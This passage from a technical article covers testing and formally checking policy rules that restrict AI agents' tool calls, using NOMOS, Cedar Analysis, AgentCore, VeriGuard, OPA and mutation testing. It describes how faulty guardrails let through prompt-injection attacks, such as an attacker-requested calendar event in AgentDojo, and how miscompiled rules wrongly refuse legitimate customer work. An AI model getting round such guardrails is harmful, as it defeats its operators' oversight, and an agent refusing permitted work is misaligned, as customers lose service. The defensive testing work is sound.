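| Self-blocking | 0 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Argument mismatch | 3 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
| Unsatisfiable condition | 1 of 9 | 0 of 4 |
| Unscoped wildcard | 0 of 9 | 0 of 4 |
| All checks | 8 of 14 | 3 of 5 |

The zeros in the top row are unsurprising, since the program that graded the rules looked for the same defects as the checks. The bottom row is more informative because it shows that most of the model's rules would have been useless or harmful if the team had enforced them unchanged. One of the retail rules would have blocked every conversation.

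Switching off the confirmation check produced no broken rules by this definition, but one airline rule then required approval for eight read-only tools. Without the wildcard check, the compensation rule remained, and the argument check narrowed it to three tools that happened to take the right argument. These included the tool for booking flights and one for viewing customer details, neither of which the rule's clause mentions.

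The rules in this experiment came from a small open-weight model. A larger commercial model made fewer of these mistakes on the airline policy, but the compiler still rejected 6 of its 91 candidates for argument mismatches. One finished rule also required authentication for all 14 airline tools. Because none of those tools authenticates anyone, the rule would have refused every call. NOMOS caught it because it repeats most of its checks, though not the argument check, whenever it loads a rule file. This also gives some protection against mistakes in rules that people write or edit by hand.

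NOMOS checks each rule separately for self-blocking, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules. Suppose one of the shop's rules blocks order lookups until the agent has authenticated the customer, and another blocks authentication until the agent has looked up the order. Neither rule blocks the tool that would lift its own block, so both pass, but together they prevent the agent from doing either step. Yu and colleagues built a two-rule file with this kind of deadlock from NOMOS's own vocabulary, and it loaded without an error.

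### Policies as formulas

Cedar Analysis, which AWS released as open source in June 2025, can find certain faults that arise only when rules are combined. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* explains that the tool translates policies into formulas for an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The solver searches for values that make a formula true and can prove it if none exist.

For Cedar, the values describe a request: who is asking, which tool they want, and with what arguments. Write `permit(r)` if a given `permit` rule matches request `r`, and `forbid(r)` likewise. A policy with several rules of each type then becomes:

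```
allowed(r) = (permit1(r) OR permit2(r) OR ...)
             AND NOT (forbid1(r) OR forbid2(r) OR ...)
```

Many questions about a policy amount to asking whether some request satisfies a formula built from these parts.

| Formula | If no request satisfies it |
|---|---|
| `permit(r)` | The `permit` never allows anything |
| `NOT permit(r)` | The `permit` matches every request |
| `permit(r) AND NOT forbid(r)` | The `forbid` cancels the `permit` completely |
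| `new(r) AND NOT old(r)` | The new policy allows nothing that the old one refused |

In the last row, `old(r)` and `new(r)` stand for `allowed(r)` before and after an edit. The solver also checks the reverse, `old(r) AND NOT new(r)`. Together, the two checks show whether the new policy is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable (each policy allows something the other refuses).

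An ordinary test checks one request, such as whether Alice can view a certain document, while the solver's answer covers every possible request. AWS wrote the translator in Lean, the proof-checking language it also used for its model of Cedar, and proved that the formulas match the behaviour of the policies. So if the solver reports that a property holds, it holds for every request, and if the solver reports that it fails, at least one request breaks it.

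"Possible" here means allowed by the schema, which omits some of what the staff know about the shop. For example, the schema may define a refund amount as an integer without ruling out negative values. Two policies that differ only for negative refunds would then count as different, even if the shop never issues one.

### What the solver finds

AWS illustrates the analysis with policies for an online shop. In one, the author wanted to let gold and platinum customers have refunds of up to $1,000, but joined the two tiers with `&&` (and) instead of `||` (or). In simplified form:

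```
permit refunds
when { tier == "Gold" && tier == "Platinum" }
```

A customer has only one tier, so the condition can never be true. The schema validator accepts the condition because every name and type is correct, but the solver can prove that no request satisfies it. Without the analysis, the shop would discover the mistake when it refused a refund to a gold or platinum customer.

The opposite mistake is a condition that is always true:

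```
permit bulk discounts
when { quantity >= 100 || quantity < 100 || tier == "Platinum" }
```

Every quantity is either at least 100 or less than 100, so this rule allows all bulk discounts regardless of the customer's tier. A person might notice the problem in three short lines, but would find it much harder to spot if the two halves were far apart or the overlap were less exact.

AWS's next example has two rules that each look reasonable. A `permit` allows gold customers refunds under $100, and a `forbid` blocks refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Every request that matches the `permit` also matches the `forbid`, which overrides it, so the `permit` has no effect. Checking the rules one at a time would not reveal this, because each matches some requests.

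The analysis also helps when someone edits a policy that already works. In AWS's example, a rule allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. An editor changes the exception so that it applies only when such an order has more than 200 items. The new rule allows discounts on orders of 50 to 200 items that include limited-edition products, which the original didn't, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter.

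| Order | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 73 items, some limited-edition | deny | allow |
| 250 items, some limited-edition | deny | deny |
| 73 items, none limited-edition | allow | allow |
| 30 items, none limited-edition | deny | deny |

The extra condition narrows the exception, so the discount now also covers limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items. Cedar Analysis reports the new policy as "more permissive" for bulk discounts and "equivalent" for refunds, which the edit did not change. A reviewer who sees the first result knows to ask whether the editor intended to allow more discounts.

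Tidying up a policy can cause the reverse problem. AWS gives the example of a photo-sharing app with one rule that lets people view their own photos and any public photo. To make the rule easier to read, a developer splits it into three: owners may view their photos, anyone may view photos, and nobody may view private photos. The comparison shows that the new version is less permissive. The `forbid` rule overrides the owners' `permit` rule, so people can no longer see their own private photos. Moving the privacy condition into the rule that lets anyone view photos fixes this, and the solver then proves that the old and new policies are equivalent.

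The command-line version of Cedar Analysis also looks for a `permit` that is redundant because another one already covers all its requests, and for actions that the policy always denies. AWS describes the tool as a demonstration of what the translator makes possible, and other developers can build more checks on it.

### When AgentCore runs the analysis

AgentCore uses these checks at several points before a policy takes effect. When an administrator describes a policy in plain English, a language model drafts the Cedar code and the service validates it against the schema. If the draft passes, Cedar Analysis checks it for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions, and the findings guide corrections to the draft. AWS reports that this loop makes the generated policies significantly more accurate, but gives no figures. According to AWS's *PolicyGenerationAsset*,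 the service returns each candidate policy with its findings, so the administrator can consider them when choosing one.

The analyzer also checks policies that people write themselves. By default, AWS refuses to create a policy if the analyzer finds a problem. Another setting runs the analyzer but creates the policy anyway. The *createPolicy method* reference on pub.dev suggests this setting for testing or while the schema is still changing, and recommends the default for production.

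The override may also be useful in production, because a flagged policy can be intentional. For example, AWS documents an emergency stop, a `forbid` with no conditions, that is meant to deny everything. An analyzer that looks for such policies would presumably flag it.

When the administrator attaches policies to a gateway, AgentCore analyzes the whole set together. This stage can catch a `forbid` in one policy that cancels a `permit` in another. If it finds such an error, the operation fails and returns a description of the problem.

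AgentCore does a related calculation while the agent is running. When the agent requests its list of tools, the gateway works out which ones the policy would always deny and leaves them out. AWS presents this as a safety benefit, since the agent cannot try to use a tool it hasn't been shown. It could also make a policy bug harder to notice. Someone might override the findings and install the rule that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. If no other rule allowed refunds, the refund tool would disappear from the list, the agent would have no reason to call it, and the log might show no refused refunds to investigate.

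### Rules about earlier calls

Cedar Analysis reasons about one request at a time, so it would not find the authentication deadlock that NOMOS catches. In a Cedar version of the retail policy, each request would include whether the user is authenticated. The solver would accept the rule because requests from authenticated users can succeed. It has no information about which tools must run before a user counts as authenticated. NOMOS has that information in its engineer's table, so it can find the deadlock with a simple comparison of names.

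Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar, supports rules about earlier calls. The software news site InfoQ (2026) reported that a policy set with such rules cannot be analyzed formally, and that AWS gave this as its reason for creating a separate language instead of adding the feature to Cedar.

The order of events is also a new source of mistakes in rules. InfoQ points out that agents often make several tool calls at once, so a policy that works when calls happen one after another can fail when they overlap. A team that moves its rules to Dogwood can express more of its written policy, but has to find these mistakes by testing.

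### Proving code against a written contract

Some systems write their policies in a general-purpose language such as Python, which is much harder to analyze than Cedar. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write both a Python policy function and a contract that the function must satisfy. The contract consists of preconditions, which describe the inputs, and postconditions, which describe what must be true of the result. For the shop's refund limit, it might look like this:

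```
precondition:    the amount is a positive whole number
policy function: returns allow or deny
postcondition:   if the result is allow, the amount is at most 500
```

The system first resolves ambiguities in the request, with the user's help if available, and runs automatically generated tests on the function. A program called Nagini then tries to prove that every input meeting the preconditions gives a result meeting the postconditions. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and revises the code or the contract, up to a fixed number of attempts.

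The proof can succeed even when the contract is wrong. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the model can make mistakes when it writes the contract, so a user has to check that the contract matches their intent. If the model misread the limit as $5,000, it could write a function and a contract that both use $5,000, and the proof would succeed.

The proof also doesn't cover the function's inputs. While the agent is running, another model reads the agent's text and fills in the arguments of the policy function. If that model reads a refund of $5,000 as $500, the function will correctly allow $500, and the shop may pay out $5,000.

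On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate to zero with all four models tested. A language model that judged whether actions complied with the policy also reduced the rate to zero, so this result is little evidence of the value of the proofs. Agents completed more of their ordinary tasks with VeriGuard than with the model judge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks on average, compared with 40.2% under the judge.

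Most of that difference seems to come from how VeriGuard responds to a violation. The agent completed 44.6% of its tasks when VeriGuard only blocked the offending tool call, and 63.3% when VeriGuard also told the agent which policy it had violated and asked for a new plan. In the paper's breakdown by component, attack success had already reached zero before the proof step.

### Rules that pass every check

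A static check compares a rule with something else in writing, such as a schema, another rule, an earlier version or a contract, any of which may differ from what the author meant. The earlier refund rule uses `< 500` where the requirement is "$500 or less". A static check can miss this error because the rule uses real names and correct types, and allows some refunds while refusing others. Cedar Analysis can prove that changing `<` to `<=` would make the policy more permissive, but not whether the change would fix a bug or create one.

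Yu and colleagues found a more damaging example while developing NOMOS on a telephone company's policy, which requires the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every static check because the tool exists and the condition can be evaluated for it. The same condition was correct for another tool, where it stopped the agent from restoring a customer's phone line while a bill was overdue.

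A rule can also pass the static checks while enforcing too little. The policy that Yu and colleagues wrote for AgentDojo's travel suite lets the agent create a calendar event only if the user asked for that title and those participants. The compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some kind of change. In one test, the user's request to send an email satisfied the rule, so the agent also created a calendar event that an attacker had requested. A separate compilation of the same policy produced a rule that checked the title and would have refused the call. Both rules were well-formed and passed the static checks.

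## Unit tests for individual rules

A unit test runs a rule on a made-up tool call and fails if the result differs from the decision that the test's author wrote down in advance. For the shop's limit of "$500 or less", the call might be a $500 refund on a 30-day-old order, with "allow" as the expected decision. The rule with `< 500` returns "deny", so the test fails and exposes the bug that the static checks missed. The tests don't involve an agent or move any money, so the shop can run hundreds of them after every edit.

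### Examples inside a rule

The example commands that a Codex rule can include work as unit tests. The main example in OpenAI's documentation concerns `gh pr view`, a command that displays a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) from GitHub. The rule makes Codex ask the user before running the command outside the sandbox. With the test cases left out, it looks like this:

```
prefix_rule(
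    pattern   = ["gh", "pr", "view"],
    decision  = "prompt",
    match     = [ ... ],
    not_match = [ ... ],
)
```

Codex splits a command into words and compares the first words with `pattern`. The `match` list holds commands the rule should apply to, and `not_match` holds commands it shouldn't.

| Command | List | Opening words |
|---|---|---|
| `gh pr view 7888` | `match` | `gh pr view` |
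| `gh pr view --repo openai/codex` | `match` | `gh pr view` |
| `gh pr view 7888 --json title,body,comments` | `match` | `gh pr view` |
| `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` | `not_match` | `gh pr --repo` |

Codex checks these examples when it loads the rules, so the author can find a mistake before the rule takes effect. Misspelling `view` in the pattern would make all three `match` examples fail. Shortening the pattern to `gh pr` would make the rule cover every pull request command, so the `not_match` example would fail.

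The command in `not_match` also displays a pull request, but its words are in a different order, so the rule doesn't cover it. The example documents this limitation. Codex needs another rule to ask about that wording too.

The examples only test whether the rule matches. If someone changed `prompt` to `allow`, all four would still pass. A separate command, part of the same experimental feature, shows the decision:

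```
codex execpolicy check --rules default.rules -- gh pr view 7888
```

The command prints the strictest decision among the matching rules, along with those rules and any reasons given for them. The user can list several rule files to see how they combine. For example, adding a company file that forbids all `gh` commands changes the decision from `prompt` to `forbidden`. The command doesn't check the decision against an expected one, so a team that wants an automatic test has to write a script to compare the two.

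### Tests in separate files

In Open Policy Agent (OPA), tests are ordinary Rego rules whose names begin with `test_`, and the command `opa test` runs them. A Rego version of the refund limit and two tests for it could look like this:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "refund"
    input.amount <= 500
}

test_refund_at_limit_allowed if {
    allow with input as {"tool": "refund", "amount": 500}
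}

test_refund_over_limit_denied if {
    not allow with input as {"tool": "refund", "amount": 501}
}
```

The words `with input as` supply the made-up call. A test can also replace stored data or a function. For example, it can replace the function that verifies a user's token with one that accepts a dummy token, but then the test doesn't check the real verification. To test many amounts, the author can write one test that reads the cases from a data file.

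OPA's documentation shows how a test fails, using an example policy that lets anyone create a user and lets users view their own profiles. All four tests pass at first. Deleting the rule for creating users causes only one to fail, the test that expects this request to succeed. Two of the three tests that still pass expect a refusal, and they would pass even if the policy had no rules.

Tests that expect a refusal can also hide errors. If a built-in function fails, for instance because a rule divides by zero, OPA normally treats the expression as undefined. The rule then doesn't allow the request, so the test passes because of the error. The `--strict-builtin-errors` option makes OPA report the error instead. If a misspelled name means that no tests run, `opa test` counts that as a success unless the `--fail-on-empty` option is set.

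Cisco uses OPA's tests in DefenseClaw, its security software for AI agents. Cisco's *Testing policies* recommends one test per scenario and a new test for each branch added to a rule. Each test should contain its own input and have a name that describes the outcome, such as `test_block_on_critical`. The command `make rego-test` runs the tests in continuous integration, which automatically checks each proposed change and can block changes that fail.

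Firma, a system that enforces Cedar policies on agents' requests, keeps each test in a small file containing one request and the expected decision. If the expected decision is to deny but the policy allows the request, the test command fails and prints "expected DENY, got ALLOW". Firma uses the same schema in testing and in live use, so a test also fails if it names an action that the schema doesn't define.

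Firma's requests have 13 required facts, and the test command fills in any that the author omits. By default, the agent has an unlimited budget and has made no earlier transfers. These defaults keep the files short, but a test of a daily transfer limit has to set the day's total, or it will only check an agent's first transfer. The default time is the current time, so a test of a rule that depends on the date can pass today and fail next month unless the test sets the time.

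### Testing what the live system uses

A passing test is only informative if the live system evaluates the policy in the same way as the test. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks agents' actions against policies, can evaluate a policy differently in the two settings without reporting an error. According to Microsoft's tutorial *OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends*, the toolkit looks for the OPA program when it evaluates Rego locally, and uses its own simpler evaluator if OPA isn't installed. It does the same for Cedar if it finds neither of the two full Cedar engines it supports.

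As of June 2026, Microsoft described the simpler evaluator as "perfect for development and testing". It handles default values, negation, and checks for equality, inequality and whether a field is true. It doesn't support Rego's built-in functions, such as counting items or matching text patterns, and the tutorial's list of supported patterns doesn't include "less than", which the shop's refund limit requires. A developer without OPA could therefore test the policy on one evaluator and deploy it on another, and the two might give different results.

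A developer can prevent this by specifying the engine for Cedar or by sending Rego requests to a running OPA server. In one of the toolkit's two packages, each decision has a `source` field that records which engine made it, so a test can fail if the answer came from the fallback. The other package records only the language. DefenseClaw avoids the problem by treating a missing OPA program as a test failure.

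A test must also query the same value as the enforcement point. Another sample policy in Microsoft's tutorial has a `deny` rule for requests of more than 8,192 tokens from anyone but an administrator. By default, however, the toolkit queries OPA only for `allow`, which doesn't depend on `deny` in the sample, so an analyst's web search with 10,000 tokens would go through. A unit test of `deny` would pass because that rule works as written, but a test of `allow` would reveal the problem.

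### Where expected answers come from

Someone has to decide what the right answer to each test is. Comments in the policy file can help, since they often describe what each rule is for. Microsoft's tutorial includes this policy, with its comments paraphrased here:

```
default allow = false
allow { input.tool_name == "web_search" }    # anyone may search
allow { input.role == "admin" }              # admins may do anything
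allow { input.tool_name != "file_delete" }   # nobody may delete files
```

OPA allows a request if any `allow` rule matches, so the last rule doesn't block anything and permits every tool except file deletion. The comments about administrators and file deletion also conflict. The original comment on the last rule is "Block file deletion unconditionally", so the table gives it priority.

| Request | Expected from the comments | Decision |
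|---|---|---|
| Analyst searches the web | allow | allow |
| Analyst deletes a file | deny | deny |
| Analyst runs code | deny | allow |
| Administrator deletes a file | deny | allow |

The last rule passes the most obvious test, in which an analyst deletes a file. The mistake appears only when the author also tests an unrelated tool or a different role.

Language models can write the expected answers too. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025), Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM Research describe how ToolGuard, the library that compiles a policy document into guard code, also writes tests for that code. A model finds the requirements that apply to each tool, invents examples that comply with or violate each requirement, and turns the examples into tests. For instance, a customer might try to book three economy seats when only two are left. The test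 supplies a fake reply from the seat lookup tool, so it doesn't need a real flight.

The model writes the checking code after the tests. If the code contains a type error or fails a test, the model gets the error and tries again, until every test passes or it runs out of attempts. Before the model writes the code, a person can review the examples using a display that highlights any parts of the document that no requirement covers.

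Like VeriGuard's contracts, these tests can repeat the model's misreading of the policy. Yu and colleagues point out that the assurance is limited to what the generated tests check. Zwerdling and colleagues therefore also scored the code on 61 tests that one of them wrote by hand and another reviewed. These tests covered the six airline tools that make changes.

Given a hand-made list of requirements for each tool, GPT-4.1 wrote code that passed 82% of these tests on average, compared with 80% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 31% for GPT-4o. When a model also drew up the list, GPT-4.1's average fell to 75%. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so a current one would probably do better. Tests that expected approval failed more often than tests that expected refusal. Zwerdling and colleagues attribute this to invented code that stopped the checks from running to completion. Such errors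 would turn away legitimate customers.

Each ToolGuard test covers one requirement in isolation. This makes the tests easier for a model to write, but they don't test how requirements combine. ToolGuard runs a tool only if every check for it succeeds. Suppose the model wrote separate checks for two alternative grounds for cancelling a flight, recent booking and insurance. Each check could pass its own tests, but together they would prevent a customer who met only one of the grounds from cancelling. ToolGuard is also used outside research. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a component that uses it to generate checks from policies written in plain language.

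People also make mistakes in expected answers. For example, Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules repeated the compiled rule's error about basic economy tickets. It helps to write the tests independently of the rules. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed ToolGuardian's 20 runtime scenarios together with its rules, and conclude that its perfect score shows that the code matches the specification, but not that the rules would cover a real deployment. They recommend that future tests include scenarios written by other people.

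Testers can also run the same request through two programs and compare the results, which doesn't require an expected answer. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) used this method on Oathpost, a system he built to check agents' tool calls. Oathpost evaluates each request with both a Python engine and OPA, and returns no decision if they disagree about which rules the request breaks. Shaw generated 1,360 requests with unusual values, such as enormous integers and look-alike characters, and checked whether the engines agreed. The method can't find an error that both engines share. When Shaw deliberately introduced faults into the system, the comparison missed five in code that both engines relied on, and only cases with a written expected answer caught them.

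### Rule coverage

Coverage measures how much of a policy the tests exercise. OPA reports it line by line. If the first line of a rule is uncovered, the rule's conditions were never all true at once during the tests. If a condition is uncovered, OPA never evaluated it.

OPA's documentation illustrates this by removing the test in which a user views their own profile, one of the four described earlier. The other three still pass, but the coverage report marks the first line of the profile rule as uncovered and puts the policy's coverage at 85.7%, or six of seven lines. The remaining tests check that the rule denies access to strangers, but not that it ever grants access. Some uncovered lines are harmless because OPA skips conditions that can't affect the result, and the detailed report labels those lines.

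DefenseClaw's own test command had no coverage option as of April 2026. Cisco tells developers who want the figures to run OPA directly.

*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) measured the test coverage of permissions in ten multi-agent systems built with OpenAI's software for developing agents. Each agent may use some tools and not others. In an airline's customer service system, for example, the agent that answers questions must not change seat bookings. A test covers this restriction only if the record shows a refusal or an attempted call, not merely that the agent didn't change a seat.

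Kahani and Bagherzadeh had a language model write prompts to test each permission and restriction. The prompts got agents to use 54 of 75 permitted combinations of agent and tool. Prompts designed to elicit forbidden calls produced violations for 23 of 248 restrictions. Full coverage is hard to reach this way because the tests depend on how the agents respond. Unit tests can cover every restriction because they send the forbidden calls straight to the policy engine, without needing an agent to attempt them.

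Tests with full coverage can still miss bugs. A single test of a $120 refund makes every condition of the shop's `permit` rule true, whether the rule uses `< 500` or `<= 500`.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether tests would detect a mistake in the code. A program creates a mutant by making a small change to the code, such as replacing `<=` with `<`, and then reruns the tests. The mutant is caught if any test fails and survives if they all pass.

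Suppose the shop has corrected its limit to `<= 500` and still forbids refunds on orders over 90 days old. It has three tests: a $120 refund after 30 days (allow), a $120 refund after 100 days (deny), and a $650 refund after 30 days (deny). Each rule matches at least one of these requests, so the tests cover the whole policy. Running them against four mutants of the policy gives a less favourable result.

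| Change to the policy | Result with three tests | Test that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 90-day rule | caught | $120 after 100 days |
| Delete the limit on the amount | caught | $650 after 30 days |
| Change `<= 500` to `< 500` | survives | add $500 after 30 days |
| Change 90 days to 60 | survives | add $120 after 80 days |

The shop can use the survivors to decide which tests to add. A test that expects a refusal should use a request that breaks only one rule. If the $650 refund were for a 100-day-old order, the 90-day rule would block it even after someone deleted the limit on the amount, and the test would still pass. Shaw's test cases reduce this risk by recording both the expected final decision and which rules should fail.

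Some mutants survive because the change doesn't affect the rule's behavior. If all refunds are in whole dollars, `<= 500` and `< 501` always give the same result, so no test can tell them apart. The survival rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of mistakes that the tests would miss.

In July 2026, Ravindran and Deochake named rule-coverage tests and mutation tests as future needs. They had already done something similar by hand. When they removed the rules about combinations of actions from one version of ToolGuardian, it wrongly allowed 4 of the 20 scenarios, so the scenarios would have caught the loss of those rules.

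Researchers have applied mutation testing to ordinary access control policies, but published studies of agents mostly mutate something other than the rules a policy engine evaluates. Shaw made 350 mutants of Oathpost's two engines and their shared code, left the policy unchanged, and ran 1,539 test cases on each mutant. Of the mutants that loaded, 66% made the engines disagree on at least one case, and 25% survived every case. Shaw did not remove mutants that behaved identically to the original, so the tests may be better than the 25% survival rate suggests.

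In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), Kahani and Bagherzadeh changed permissions and other parts of the ten systems from their coverage study. They tested 1,084 altered versions, called mutants, by prompting agents running on GPT-4.1 mini. Three of their test suites imitated common practice: a developer's quick checks, a random sample, and tests of whether the agents complete ordinary tasks. A fourth suite tested every permission and restriction.

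| Type of mutant | Share caught by the three ordinary suites |
|---|---|
| Restriction deleted | 19–28% |
| Restriction turned into a permission | 49–62% |
| Any change that let an agent make a forbidden call | 40–56% |

Deleted restrictions were the hardest change to detect, but this result is weak evidence about wrongful allows. In these systems, an agent also needed explicit permission to use a tool, so deleting the restriction did not make the tool available. The other two rows are more relevant. An ordinary task rarely gives an agent a reason to try a forbidden tool, so the tests often pass when the restriction is gone. The fourth suite detected every mutant, but only because Kahani and Bagherzadeh excluded any that its tests could not detect.

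They also note that if a model never attempted a forbidden call unprompted, the ordinary suites would catch none of the mutants that permit such a call. A guardrail is therefore harder to test through normal tasks when the agent behaves better.

Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, introduced seven defects into the τ²-bench airline agent, whose policy is in its prompt. One defect deleted the clause that allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and another reversed a condition. Yadav compared the benchmark's 50 hand-written tasks with 90 scenarios that a model generated from the policy. A suite counted as detecting a defect if its pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. The hand-written tasks detected none of the defects, and the generated suite detected one, an instruction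 to transfer every customer to a human.

None of the generated scenarios covered the deleted cancellation clause, so they could not detect its loss. Thirteen of the hand-written tasks involved the clause, but the agent had passed only two of them before the deletion. Even if it had then failed both, the pass rate over 50 tasks would have fallen by only four percentage points. The agent actually did better on those 13 tasks after the deletion, because it had been applying the clause too strictly.

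Averaging also hid a much more obvious fault. The agent had previously passed three tasks that needed its tool for cancelling bookings. When Yadav removed the tool, the agent failed all three, but its total score rose from 25 to 27 out of 50 because its results on other tasks varied from run to run. Unit tests of a deterministic policy engine don't have this variation, so a team can reject any change that fails even one test.

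## Replaying recorded calls and trial runs on live traffic

Unit tests cover only the calls their authors thought of, and agents make others, so a team can also try a policy on real calls before letting it block anything. In replay, a program runs the policy on recorded tool calls and records each decision. In log-only mode, the live system evaluates the policy on each new call and records the decision without enforcing it.

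### The NOMOS preflight

A count of refused calls is of little use unless the team can tell good refusals from bad ones. Yu and colleagues judge them by how the whole conversation turned out. Before NOMOS, their compiler, releases a set of rules, it can run a check they call the behavioral preflight:

1. Take transcripts of the agent working with no rules in force.
2. Keep the runs that the benchmark scored as successful.
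3. Go through each of those runs in order and decide, at every call, whether the new rules would have refused it.
4. For each pairing of a rule and a tool, work out the share of calls that the rule would have refused.
5. Flag the pairing for repair if the share reaches 90%.

The idea is that a sound rule seldom interferes with conversations that ended well, while a self-defeating rule constantly does. The check needs no language model or invented test cases, and each decision takes about three microseconds. Mondl and colleagues also replayed recordings, but to measure how much of the written policy their rules covered.

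The replay tracks what has happened so far, such as whether the customer has confirmed a change and whether the agent has already used up that confirmation, so each decision should match what the live program would return at that point in the conversation. Yu and colleagues report one exception, a retail call that the live program allowed but the rules blocked on replay.

### The backwards telecom rule

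The compiler's rule for the telephone company was backwards. It forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, yet it had passed every static check. Yu and colleagues tested the rule by replaying 456 recorded runs, of which 96 were successful.

| Tool | Calls in successful runs | Refused | Share refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a payment request | 49 | 47 | 95.9% | flagged |
| Restore a phone line | 44 | 0 | 0% | kept |

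Of the 96 successful runs, 49 included a payment request, so the rule would have interfered with about half of them.

Both rows use the same condition, that the customer has an overdue bill. The condition is right for restoring a line but wrong for requesting payment, so the preflight reports pairings of rule and tool. Deleting the whole rule would have let the agent restore lines for customers who still owed money. Deleting only the bad pairing keeps that protection but leaves the original instruction unenforced, so the agent could request payment of a bill that isn't overdue.

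Yu and colleagues set the line at 90% because the rule let two of the 49 payment requests through. A test that flagged only pairings with every call refused would have missed the defect, or might have flagged it in a small batch of recordings and then dropped the flag as more came in. But they chose 90% with this one faulty rule in mind, so there is little evidence that it would separate good rules from bad ones elsewhere.

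### Airline and retail

No pairing in the airline or retail rules reached the line, so the preflight left both sets unchanged.

| Policy | Recorded runs | Pairings | Pairings that refused any call | Highest share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 250 | 16 | 11 | 83.3% (5 of 6 flight bookings) |
| Retail | 456 | 24 | 12 | 31.6% (12 of 38 order cancellations) |

The next highest airline figure was for the tool that changes flights, at 31 of 43 calls (72.1%). These rates are high for rules that are not supposed to interfere with the agent's work. Most of the refusals occur because NOMOS requires a new "yes" for each change. If a customer approves two bookings at once and the agent makes both, the replay allows the first, which uses up the confirmation, and refuses the second.

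In the recording, the second booking goes through and the conversation continues. A live agent would receive an error naming the rule and the clause behind it, and could ask the customer again. The 83.3% is therefore the share of recorded calls that the rules would have refused, which may be much higher than the share of customers who would fail to get a booking. In the earlier comparison of rule sets, the agent's average success on airline tasks rose with the rules in force.

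A live agent doesn't always recover so well. In one airline run, a booking failed because of a data-format error, and the agent retried it without asking the customer to confirm again. The program refused the retry because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent then apologised for a "system restriction" and transferred the customer to a human, an outcome that no recording of the unprotected agent could have shown.

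The number of refusals can also change. When Yu and colleagues replayed the rules over the unprotected retail runs, the rules refused 159 calls. In the same number of live runs, the rules refused 208, though the two counts treat confirmations slightly differently.

Some of the rates are also based on very few calls. If the rules had refused the sixth flight booking too, the preflight would have flagged a rule that was working as intended. Another airline pairing requires confirmation before the agent sends a compensation certificate. The agent never sent one in a successful run, and Yu and colleagues list that pairing as unobserved rather than passed.

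A successful run can still contain a forbidden call. By their count, 52 of the 239 successful retail runs and 17 of the 98 successful airline runs broke at least one clause of the policy. In most of the retail cases, the agent made a second change after a single "yes", which a looser reading of the confirmation clause would permit. Under either reading, some of the refusals that the preflight counts against a rule are correct.

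### An error in both sets of rules

The preflight didn't flag the compiled rule that wrongly blocked cabin upgrades on basic economy tickets. Even counting every other rule on the same tool, refusals came to only 72.1%.

Yu and colleagues also replayed their hand-written reference rules over the same recordings and compared the decisions.

| Policy | Refused by compiled rules | Refused by reference rules | Refused by both |
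|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 228 | 234 | 228 |
| Retail | 159 | 190 | 153 |

This comparison can reveal wrongful allows, whereas the preflight looks only for excessive refusals. On retail, the compiled rules allowed 37 calls that the reference rules refused. On airline, the comparison missed the wrongly blocked basic economy upgrades because the reference rules also refused all 228 calls that the compiled rules refused, including those upgrades.

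A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, revealed the error when it reviewed every refusal in the successful runs using the full policy and conversation. It judged 21 of the 43 airline refusals unjustified. Eighteen of these depended on whether one "yes" can cover several changes. The other three blocked cabin upgrades that kept the same flights, which the policy allows. Yu and colleagues found a fourth wrongful block among the refusals the model had upheld. The model had missed it because its interpretation of the clause contained the same error as the rule.

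All 15 calls that the rule refused in the successful runs were attempts to change only the cabin. In the remaining 11, the model flagged problems that the compiled rules don't check, such as how the agent had presented the price. Those refusals may have been justified, but not for the reason stated in the rule.

The model was not a reliable judge either. In a separate review of 160 calls, its verdict differed from that of the reference rules 77 times, and in 30 of those cases the transcript showed that the model had made a factual error. For example, it classified bookings made 23 hours earlier as outside the 24-hour cancellation window. Someone had to check the transcripts to find out which verdict was right.

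The shared mistake also slightly inflated the unprotected agent's measured violation rate. The reference rules had flagged ten cabin-only changes as violations, although nothing else was wrong with them. Without those ten, the airline rate falls from 66.3% to 63.5%.

Replay can also test a repair. After fixing mismatched arguments in the AgentDojo rules, Yu and colleagues replayed the repaired rules over the 59 recorded runs in which an attack had succeeded. The rules blocked at least one of the attacker's calls in every run. Replaying attacks does not measure how much the rules disrupt ordinary work, and they disrupted the messaging tasks severely. The team did not run the preflight on these suites, so it is unclear whether it would have given any warning.

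### Trial policies in AgentCore

Amazon's AgentCore can try a policy on live traffic. Each policy's enforcement mode is either `ACTIVE` or `LOG_ONLY`. The engine evaluates every policy on each request, but only the `ACTIVE` ones determine the decision. It records which `LOG_ONLY` policies matched the request and which would have changed the decision had they been active. AWS calls such a change a decision flip.

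Suppose the shop currently refuses refunds on orders more than 90 days old and wants to shorten the limit to 60 days. It adds a trial `forbid` rule for orders more than 60 days old and leaves its two existing rules active.

| Refund | Age of order | Decision now | Trial rule matches | Decision flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 30 days | allow | no | no |
| $120 | 75 days | allow | yes | yes |
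| $120 | 100 days | deny | yes | no |
| $650 | 75 days | deny | yes | no |

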